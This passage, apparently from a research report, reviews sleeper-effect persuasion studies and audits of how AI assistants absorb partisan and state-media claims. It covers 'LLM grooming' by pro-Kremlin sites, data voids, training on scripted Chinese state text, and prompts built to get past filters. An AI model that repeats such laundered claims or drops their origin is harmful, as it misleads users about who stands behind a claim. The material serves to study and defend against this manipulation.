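| Experiment 2: irritating phrases and note that restated the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Experiment 2: irritating phrases and note that did not restate it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

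The more completely a cue suppressed the article's influence at first, the more that influence recovered later. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the first opinion score is used to calculate both columns. If a group happens to score low at first, the cue will seem to have fully suppressed the article's influence, and the group's score will also tend to rise later. Even so, rises of around 0.4 were far larger than any Gillig and Greenwald had found.

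Greenwald himself then joined a long effort to find conditions that reliably produce the sleeper effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments, 16 of them run on computers. In a single session, participants read dozens of short messages about invented products or public policy, learned who was behind each one, and gave their opinions either immediately or after up to 20 other tasks.

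In the first four experiments the source appeared above the message, as it had in most earlier research, and no sleeper effect appeared. When the researchers moved the source to a later screen, one experiment produced a clear rise, but a nearly exact repetition did not. Of the 26 computer tests, five showed a significant rise, and in four of those the source came after the message. Tests with the source after the message averaged 0.065 on the researchers' index of upward trend, which is tiny but statistically reliable. Tests with the source before or alongside the message averaged −0.016.

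The last experiment used the old article on the four-day week and Gruder's strongest cue. Six weeks later, the researchers reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone. Agreement had risen by 0.30 standard deviations among students given the editor's note after the article, and had fallen by 0.08, which could be chance, among those given it before. Only 8.4 per cent of the students could correctly say what was in the note.

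Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the effect appears reliably if people pick out the message's important arguments, learn of the discounting cue only afterwards, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the source is. Few people read this way outside a laboratory.

### Why a discount might wear off

Because order mattered, Pratkanis and colleagues proposed a third explanation, after forgetting and dissociation, called the differential decay hypothesis. It holds that the message and the cue act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different rates. Earlier experiments had shown that when people hear two opposing messages in quick succession, the second is more influential at first, but the effect of the first lasts longer. A cue that comes after a message should therefore have a strong effect that fades quickly.

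Two fading effects can add up to a rising one, as this example with invented numbers shows. The message's effect starts at 1.0 and halves every four weeks, while the cue's effect starts at −0.8 and halves every week. After *t* weeks the net effect is 1.0 × ½^(*t*/4) − 0.8 × ½^*t*. The last column uses a weaker cue, which starts at −0.2 and fades at the same rate.

| Weeks | Message alone | Strong cue | Message with strong cue | Message with weak cue |
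|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.20 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the strong cue, persuasion more than doubles in two weeks and then declines, which is an absolute sleeper effect. With the weak cue, persuasion only falls, but it loses 0.14 in two weeks instead of the 0.29 it would lose without any cue, which is a relative sleeper effect. Persuasion rises at first only if the cue is losing force faster than the message, which at these half-lives requires a cue at least a quarter as strong as the message. In both cases, the distrusted message catches up with the same message without a cue but never overtakes it.

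The timing of a study's measurements also matters. A researcher who measured opinions only at the start and after eight weeks would see a change from 0.20 to 0.25 and might report that nothing had happened. One of the computer experiments showed a rise over the shorter delays and then a fall over the longer ones.

The three explanations are hard to tell apart. Forgetting fits the finding that only 8.4 per cent could recall the editor's note, but it doesn't fit the 1951 participants who remembered the sources. That second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hovland and Weiss pooled their memory results for articles that did and did not show the effect. Kumkale and Albarracín found 11 data sets that reported how many people remembered the cue, and persuasion rose more where fewer people remembered it. But people also remembered the cue less often when it came last, so the effects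 of memory and order are hard to separate.

Dissociation explains how someone can name a source if asked and still not think of it otherwise. This fits research on binding, in which people remember a claim and a source without connecting them. But dissociation alone doesn't predict that the order of cue and message matters. *The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests how it could. If people know early on how credible a source is, that knowledge shapes how they understand the message as they read. If they learn it late, they store it separately, and it affects their judgement only while its temporary connection to the message lasts.

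Differential decay explains the order, and it allows for people who remember a warning but are no longer influenced by it. However, researchers can't observe the cue's fading influence directly. They can only infer it from the difference between people who saw the cue and people who didn't, which makes the theory easy to fit to results after the fact.

For partisan claims, the difference matters because it affects what a reminder could do. If the woman has stopped connecting the figure with the party, mentioning the party should bring her doubts back. If she has forgotten the party, she needs to learn its name again. If she remembers the party but it no longer makes her doubtful, a reminder may do less.

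### The size of the effect

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The first and delayed opinion measures were 18 days apart on average. The typical study had only 27 people in the group that saw a discounting cue, too few to detect a small effect.

Across all the data, agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations, the same as among people who had read no message. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21. On average, then, the sleeper effect is relative, and Gillig and Greenwald were right about the typical experiment.

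Results varied widely around the average. When the cue came after the message and people had the ability and motivation to think about it, agreement rose by about 0.25, significantly more than among people who had read nothing. The measures of ability and motivation were whether the experimenters had people read the message more than once, how much readers already knew, and whether the subject affected them. A proposal to raise fees, for example, counted as relevant if it concerned the reader's own university but not a distant one. When the cue came before the message, agreement barely changed, whatever the reader's ability or motivation.

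The kind of cue mattered too. Notes declaring a message false produced a rise of 0.22, while sources of low credibility produced a rise of 0.02. Because all the notes had come after the message, Kumkale and Albarracín also looked separately at the nine data sets in which an untrustworthy source came last. The rise in those was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.21, hardly different from the drift among people who had read nothing. A party's name is closer to an untrustworthy source than to a note declaring the claim false, so this result is less encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the research to partisan sources.

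In an unpublished 2003 experiment, Kumkale, Albarracín and Del Vento gave participants a message from a source of low credibility on a subject that mattered to them. Agreement rose by 0.47 when participants learned of the source after the message and fell by 0.45 when they learned of it before. This suggests that a distrusted source can still produce a strong effect under the right conditions, but the confidence intervals are wide, with the first running from 0.01 to 0.93.

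The force a discounted message can regain is also limited. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites another meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which found that credible sources are initially more persuasive than less credible ones by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. If a reader's distrust of a party weakens its message by about that much, the message can regain no more than that as the distrust wears off.

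### Attention to the message or to its source

Researchers had long assumed that people retain arguments better than sources. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) proposed that what people retain better depends on what they paid attention to. They invented a student party called the Gator Party, with one advertisement for its policies and another for its candidates. Some of the 215 participants in their first experiment saw strong policies, such as higher pay for students on work-study programmes, from unimpressive candidates. Others saw impressive candidates with weak policies, such as cameras showing the length of the queue at the registrar's office.

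After giving their first opinion, participants answered questions that directed their attention to either the policies or the candidates. They gave their opinion again about 45 minutes later, on a scale from −5 to +5. Support for the unimpressive candidates with strong policies rose by 0.55 points among people who had thought about the policies, which is the familiar sleeper effect, but fell by 0.53 among people who had thought about the candidates.

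Support for the impressive candidates with weak policies showed the opposite pattern, rising by 0.40 among people who had thought about the candidates and falling by 0.26 among people who had thought about the policies. Albarracín and colleagues call this a sleeper effect for the source. People at first discounted a good source because its arguments were poor, but later forgot the arguments and kept their good impression of the source.

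Both effects appeared again in a second experiment with 74 participants. Support for the unimpressive candidates with strong policies rose by 0.72 among people who had concentrated on the policies, and support for the impressive candidates with weak policies rose by 0.50 among people who had concentrated on the candidates. But support for the unimpressive candidates stayed the same among people who had concentrated on the candidates, instead of falling as it had in the first experiment, and attention's influence on the traditional effect fell just short of statistical significance. People remembered more of whatever they had attended to, and this difference in memory statistically accounted for the changes in opinion. However, the researchers tested memory only after the final opinion question, and they found that the reverse explanation, that people recalled whatever suited their new opinion,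 worked just as well.

A third experiment, with 144 students in Turkey, used a real controversy and a one-week delay. Some students read weak arguments for joining the European Union, attributed to a professor. Those who first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness became 0.44 points more favourable over the week. Students who read the same text without rating him did not change, nor did students who read nothing.

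Albarracín and colleagues also compared long and short descriptions of sources in the older studies. Agreement with the discounted message rose by 0.13 standard deviations when the description was short and did not change when it was long. In a 1972 experiment by Weber, participants who saw the source's name 22 times in one message had become much less favourable seven weeks later (−0.76), whereas those who saw it twice had not changed. Weber's groups were small, but in both cases readers seem less likely to forget a source that takes up more of their attention.

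### Headlines and online misinformation

Recent experiments have tested the effect with material closer to what people read online. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed Americans 15 political and other news headlines, three of which the researchers had invented. In one invented story, the head of the Republican National Committee insulted President Trump in a closed meeting. A warning that an invented story was false appeared before the headline, below it or after participants had rated it. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the same headlines again, without warnings.

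If the older findings applied, a warning that came first should have kept working. It worked very well at first, when people who had seen it rated invented stories that suited their politics 1.3 points lower on a five-point scale than people who had not yet received a warning. Two weeks later, belief had returned, and people who had seen the warning first no longer differed significantly from those who had seen it last, though they remained slightly more sceptical than those who had seen it below the headline. On average, participants judged 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true, although the researchers had told everyone that all three were false.

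The result counts against the rule that a cue given beforehand prevents a sleeper effect, but the comparison with the older work isn't exact. Participants saw the headlines a second time, so both familiarity and the fading of the warning may have raised their belief. The study also had no group that never received a warning, which would have shown how much of the warning's benefit remained after two weeks. A fifth of the participants reported having seen at least one of the invented stories outside the study, where it could not have appeared, an error like those in the experiments on misremembered sources. Their belief had risen more than that of the other participants.

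Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues tested sensational language as a discounting cue in five experiments, reported in *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025). Petrova (2025) describes them for a general audience in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. In the first experiment, 503 Chinese participants rated health headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", with or without the word "Shocking!" in front. The word made people more doubtful. After 54 days they rated the headlines again, all without the word, and their belief in those that had originally carried it had gone up.

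The same thing happened after two weeks, and also when people had read a whole article under the headline. The initial drop and the later recovery were both medium-sized. The cue again came before the message, contrary to the rule from the older research.

Part of the recovery has a simpler explanation. If the sensational word makes a headline look low-quality, removing it should raise the ratings at once, without anyone forgetting anything. One experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation, since belief also rose among people whom the researchers had reminded of the original headline, including the sensational word. This result conflicts with what Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 when they reminded people of a source. Perhaps a sensational word is a matter of style that bothers readers less the second time, while a distrusted speaker remains a reason for doubt. The headlines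 were also all true, so people who came to believe them were not mistaken.

### An AI answer as a test case

None of these experiments used an AI answer. How far their conditions hold for one is therefore a matter of inference.

The message has to be strong enough for its effect to outlast the cue's. In the experiments that worked best, people read a long article closely, often twice, and underlined its main points. Someone who asks an assistant about rents may read two or three sentences while making dinner. But she asked the question herself and probably pays rent, so the subject matters more to her than the four-day week did to many students. An answer that gives reasons for a claim should be more likely to produce a sleeper effect than one that gives only a figure.

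The sleeper effect also requires the reader to have noticed the cue. If she never noticed that the claim came from a party, she has no discount to lose, and the claim persuades her fully at once. In the worked example, she would start at 1.0 instead of 0.2. After two weeks she would be at 0.71, compared with 0.51 for a reader who had noticed the party. By the eighth week both would be at 0.25. On these invented numbers, noticing the origin protects a reader for several weeks, when she may be repeating the claim to friends or deciding how to vote, and then makes no difference. The party therefore gains more when a reader misses the origin than it would from the sleeper effect.

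A citation at the end of a sentence may not meet the condition that the cue comes after the message, because it is on the same screen and a reader can look at it first. When Pratkanis and colleagues put the source directly below the message, they found no significant rise until they moved the source to a later screen. Naming the party in the same sentence as its claim is probably closer to presenting the message and cue together, which rarely produced an absolute effect.

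Laboratory conditions are most closely matched when a reader takes in the claim first and discovers its source later. She might accept the 31 per cent figure, open the link out of curiosity and find a campaign page. Or she might read in May that the party pays for "City Rent Watch". In both cases she has thought seriously about the claim before she comes across the reason to doubt it. If she then considers how trustworthy the source is, as participants in the most successful experiments did, nearly all the conditions for a sleeper effect are met. Some readers do this by asking the assistant how reliable the source is. Even then, the results for untrustworthy sources suggest at most a modest rise in the claim's persuasiveness.

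The assistant complicates the comparison because it is a source too. A reader who trusts it has a reason to accept the claim just as the party's name gives her a reason to doubt it. If she thinks mainly about how capable the assistant is, she is much like the Turkish students who rated the professor before giving their opinion. They grew more favourable to a case for which the researchers had deliberately chosen weak arguments. A reader with a good opinion of the assistant could grow more favourable to a thinly supported partisan claim in the same way, whether or not she ever distrusted the party.

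## How partisan and state-backed claims get into answers

An assistant can pick up the party's rent figure simply by searching for pages about rents in the city, finding the party's page and using it. Claims also get into answers through sites that copy them, through the text a model was trained on, and through campaigns that publish in bulk in the hope that AI systems will pick up the material. Researchers have mostly studied this with foreign state media, so most of the available numbers concern Russia and China rather than domestic parties.

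### Interested sources are free to read

Political parties and state broadcasters want people to read their pages and rarely charge for them. Newspapers often charge, and many block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages for use in answers.

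Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined state media pages in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets like Russia's RT. Among the English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the rise came after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because the broadcasters had begun to block crawlers.

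The 93 per cent figure depends partly on how broadcasters are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and that year their database moved the US government's foreign broadcasters into the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of both kinds made up only about 0.2 per cent of all English pages in 2025, so the change should matter mainly for questions about news and foreign affairs.

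The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted how often chatbots cite Russian state sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). For each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support such a view. They put the 15 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and collected 300 responses.

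About 18 per cent of the responses cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, such as RT or a site with links to Russian intelligence. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 for biased ones and 24 for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources, while Gemini, which declined some of the loaded questions, cited the fewest. The language of the question made little difference. The percentage for each type of question is based on only five questions and their translations, so one unusual question could change it considerably.

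Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, reported a higher figure in May 2026. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story, the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy, with ChatGPT at 51 per cent and Grok at 44. If all four answered the same number of questions, Claude and Gemini would have averaged a little over 20 per cent. Across all subjects the figure was about 15 per cent, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from foreign policy experts, so the results depend partly on that model's judgement.

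Retrieved pages can pull an answer towards their publisher's view, though an assistant can also cite a state outlet without adopting its view. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belonged to, using 720 questions in the languages of the rival claimants. They then had the models read state media articles before answering. The models' answers differed much more between languages when they read only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. Reading state media also made the English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups, and more in only two. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for contested borders, and the models, which include GPT-4o, are now old.

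### Data voids and "LLM grooming"

A data void is a topic with few reliable pages online, so a search for it returns mostly unreliable ones. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen, who was there to train Ukrainians. The Danish military denied that it had any such instructor. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Before the claim, the name appeared online only in reference to an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, so a search for the pilot found little except the false story.

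Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. She argues that some of these failures result from "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of material so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb or retrieve it. Her main example is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that together publish tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, a Kremlin propagandist who told a Moscow audience that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

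Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They reasoned that chatbots should cite Pravda sites on many subjects if grooming worked, but mainly on obscure ones if data voids were to blame. They wrote or borrowed 13 prompts about Kremlin claims. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major outlets had debunked, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories. In both Manchester and Bern, they entered each prompt four times in each chatbot (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok), collecting 416 responses in total.

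Only 21 responses, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Citations of Pravda sites are another possible sign of influence, and 34 responses included them, nearly all from Copilot. Of these, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts, 20 from the prompts modelled on Pravda stories, and none from prompts about the well-known claims. Four of the 34 responses used the Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the others warned readers that the claim was unverified or came from disinformation sites, but about a third presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports".

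The results fit the data-void explanation well, though the comparison is small, with only three prompts about well-known claims. They don't rule out grooming, because mass publishing should work best where nobody else has written anything, and inventing a person, such as a pilot, creates that kind of void around his name. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they think the Pravda network doesn't, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reasonable inference about the network's strategy, but it doesn't show whether bulk publishing works where a void happens to exist. The Copilot results suggest that it sometimes does.

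Neither test could show whether the Pravda material had changed what models learn in training. Both looked at answers from systems that can search the web, so a false claim may have come from a page the system had just read. Whether the publisher planned for this matters little to users, but it matters more to anyone trying to prevent it. Removing the Pravda sites would help against grooming, but a data void remains until someone publishes a reliable page.

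NewsGuard's own follow-up supports this. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the false claims and cited other propaganda sites for them. She concludes that the spread of a story matters more than any single source. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for filtering out such claims.

### Claims that arrive through another site

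The Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so citing one of its sites hides the original publisher. ISD found only two links to the network in its 300 responses, but it also found other sites relaying such material. When researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an English article on an Azerbaijani website. The article came from RT, which the EU has banned. ChatGPT listed the link next to reputable sources on the same subject, and a reader who checked it would have seen a little-known Azerbaijani outlet.

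Chinese examples look similar. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot falsely claimed that eight million had, citing AmigoNews, an English-language site in a group of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for much the same claim.

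An assistant can also undo this kind of laundering by identifying where a claim came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT about the petition. ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, which the publishers of the claim had good reason not to mention.

Sometimes the intermediary is an organisation with a respectable name. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned the foundation. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien reports on a 2026 test in which the British think tank Demos asked five models about 50 claims, some of them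 lurid, from the foundation's articles, in English, French and German.

The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52 per cent of responses. In 16.6 per cent they endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the foundation's reports as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. This last group was almost twice as large as the second, and it is the closest any of these audits comes to measuring how often a claim's origin is lost. An audit that scored responses only as true or false would probably have missed many of these cases.

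Carl Miller, one of the researchers, attributes the foundation's visibility to hundreds of small technical details on its pages. Marketing firms use similar methods, called "generative engine optimisation", to get brands into AI answers. Miller points out that these firms are developing skills that a state or political party could use, though he does not accuse them of working for states.

### What models learn in training

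A model can also learn a claim or an attitude from its training data, before it looks anything up. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens with Chinese state media, in six studies published in *Nature*. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for wording from about 730,000 articles that Chinese authorities had either scripted for newspapers or selected for an official study app.

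They found long stretches of shared wording in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the name. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have collected most of the text.

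Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could complete distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. Given the first ten words, the models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

Next, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had smaller effects. Chinese text might be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to propaganda, but the government's scripts had an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese text. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written for general readers at Good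 Authority, the team warns that text added last tends to influence a model more than text mixed in from the start, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect.

The commercial models behaved as this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75 per cent of cases, but chose it only about half the time for questions on other subjects. Among 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models also tended to give more favourable answers about the governments of those with less press freedom when asked in the local language than in English.

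The published tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated them on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone proves little, but together with the training experiment it is strong evidence that press control affects models' answers.

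States can influence AI models without planning to. The team has no evidence that governments deliberately aimed their media at the models. The states wrote for their own citizens, published the text for free and suppressed competing accounts, and the models learned from what remained. The effect should be strongest in languages with little other text. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of all web pages in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, compared with 0.2 per cent in Chinese.

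Training passes on a general slant as well as particular claims, and a slant is harder to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that models framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position in 16 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts and 6 per cent of responses to English prompts. They refused slightly less often in Chinese. Users can tell from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but a reframed answer looks like any other, and the model has no page to cite for it.

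### Decisions inside AI companies

The sources behind an answer also depend on choices unrelated to propaganda. Klonick and DiResta call the result "invisible source skew". Besides the sudden drop in Reddit citations in August 2026, they describe an earlier one in September 2025, when Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10 per cent to about 2. Outsiders needed weeks to arrive at even tentative explanations for the earlier drop. A popular one is that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, which cut off pages lower down the list. The analytics firm Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI might have rebalanced its sources on purpose.

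The search engine an assistant uses may affect the political leaning of its sources. According to FDD, Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google, while ChatGPT has used a mixture of Bing and Google. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) reports that Google favours centrist and left-leaning sources and that Bing returns more right-leaning ones. A developer that switched search engines to save money could therefore shift that leaning unintentionally, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

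Companies also decide which questions get an AI answer. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same searches on Google in 2024 and 2025. AI summaries appeared for 1 per cent of Covid searches in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025. Only half of the Covid summaries showed references, compared with 92 per cent of summaries on other subjects, so readers were less likely to see a source on a subject that attracts many politically motivated claims.

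Aral and colleagues link the change to President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms over misinformation, and write that it happened almost overnight. They only have snapshots from autumn 2024 and from late summer and autumn 2025, so their data can't show when in between Google made the change, or why.

### Why the audits disagree

Published failure rates range from 5 per cent to more than half, largely because the audits counted different things.

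| Audit | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | Support for the false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same prompts | A citation of a Pravda site | 8% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from a fake human rights group | Answers that served the propaganda | 16.6% |
| ISD, in Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine, in five languages | A citation of a Russian state source | 18% |
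| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions on 15 false stories | Failure to debunk the story fully | about 25% |
| NewsGuard, in Sadeghi | False claims from the Pravda network | Repetition of the claim | about 33% |
| Forum AI, in News Times | Foreign policy questions | A citation of state-controlled media | 35% |
| FDD | About 180 questions on three conflicts | A citation of "state-aligned" media | 57% |

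FDD's figure is the highest, mainly because its definition includes Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government largely funds. By FDD's count, the chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52 per cent of the time. The database that Li and colleagues used also lists the broadcaster as state-controlled, but the quality ratings in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) place it among high-quality news sources. FDD also ended every question with "Cite your sources", which encourages long lists of citations.

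The number of sources an assistant cites in an answer strongly affects the chance that at least one is a state outlet. If each source has a 3 per cent chance of being a state outlet, independently of the others, an answer with five sources has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.97⁵), and an answer with 20 sources has a 46 per cent chance. Two assistants with the same rate of state outlets per source could therefore get very different scores when the measure is the share of answers that cite one.

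Leading questions raise the numbers too. ISD used equal numbers of neutral, biased and malicious questions, so its 18 per cent is the average of the rates for the three types. Nobody outside the companies knows the real mix, but if nine in ten questions were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the figure would be 12 per cent for the same chatbots.

Alyukov and colleagues made a similar complaint about NewsGuard's 33 per cent figure. They wrote that NewsGuard had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, had not published its full list of prompts, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as repetitions of it. NewsGuard maintains that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact. Outsiders can't determine who is right without the full prompts and answers.

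The July 2026 experiment by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard is the most useful for judging ordinary risk because it compared AI answers with the search results people would otherwise have used. The researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

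An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time. For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures, meaning AI answers that never challenged the story and search pages where every relevant link repeated it uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Their advantage may be larger in practice, since a search page passed if it had a single good link, which the reader might never open.

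AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on few answers. The AI tools mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, which suggests that the chatbots did better because of how they handled these pages, not because they avoided them. Claude was a partial exception, because its unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

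The good result might not hold for stories that nobody has checked. NewsGuard had already identified and checked all 15 stories, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data.

The companies objected to some of the tests. Google told NPR that many of the responses counted as failures had given useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo responded similarly. Microsoft said that its answers draw on search results and that users should check the sources. The failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. After the Demos test, OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished between its raw models and its finished product. Both objections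 are fair, since a developer's version may lack the searches and filters that ordinary users get.

Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to point out when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint. It also asked to see the data behind Forum AI's study. The other three companies in that study did not comment.

### Domestic politics

There is much less evidence on claims from domestic parties, campaigns and advocacy groups than on foreign propaganda. The closest audits measure the political lean of the news outlets that assistants cite, and their results don't all agree.

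Yang analysed 366,000 citations from real users' conversations with AI search systems in the spring of 2025. About 9 per cent led to news outlets, which Yang classified by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them more on Twitter. Most were in the centre. Left-leaning outlets made up 14.5 per cent of news citations for OpenAI's models, 23.6 per cent for Perplexity's and 26.3 per cent for Google's, while right-leaning outlets never exceeded 1.2 per cent. When users chose between two answers, the lean of the cited outlets made no measurable difference, so companies have little commercial reason to correct that lean.

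Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries cited fewer left-leaning outlets and more centrist, right-leaning and unreliable ones than ordinary Google results did. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because Yang measured where the citations lean overall, while Aral and colleagues measured how they differ from ordinary results, which already lean left.

Outside the United States, the pattern can be reversed. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic assistant and matched 153 of its references to outlets in a national media survey; 57 per cent of these went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. Only nine outlets were involved, so one or two popular sites could account for the result.

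An outlet's political lean is a poor guide to where a particular claim began. A left-leaning newspaper may report a party's figure and name the party, while a centrist local site copies the same figure without naming anyone. The pages of parties, think tanks and advocacy groups would mostly fall among the 91 per cent of citations that were not news, and Yang did not examine which of those sources had a stake in what they published.

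Foreign propaganda is easier to audit than domestic partisan claims. Researchers can check citations against a list of state outlets, or take a false story and see whether an assistant repeats it. No equally accepted list exists of people and groups with a stake in domestic issues, and partisan claims are often true but selective. The rent figure would pass nearly every test described here. It may be accurate, in which case an audit of false claims would not catch it, and "City Rent Watch" is on no list of state media. An assistant may also find few other pages about rents in a single city.

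## What synthesis does to a claim's origin

After finding the party's page, an assistant has to condense it and several others into a few sentences. The answer may keep the 31 per cent figure but omit the party's name, or it may credit the figure to somebody else. The table shows five ways the rent claim can change at this stage. All of the table's wording is fictional.

| Change | In the sources | In the answer |
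|---|---|---|
| The speaker disappears | "Rents are up 31 per cent since this council took office, the opposition party says." | "Rents are up 31 per cent since this council took office." |
| An estimate or opinion becomes a fact | "We believe rents may have risen by as much as 31 per cent." | "Rents have risen by 31 per cent." |
| Opposed sources merge into one voice | The party blames the council for a 31 per cent rise. The council says its new homes have slowed the rise. | "Council policy drove rents up 31 per cent, though new homes have slowed the rise." |
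| A reputable source lends its credibility | The statistics office counts 84,000 rented homes. The party says rents are up 31 per cent. | "The city has 84,000 rented homes, and rents are up 31 per cent (statistics office)." |
| A false origin passes for a true one | A campaign video with a forged statistics office logo gives the figure. | "According to the statistics office, rents are up 31 per cent." |

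### Real cases

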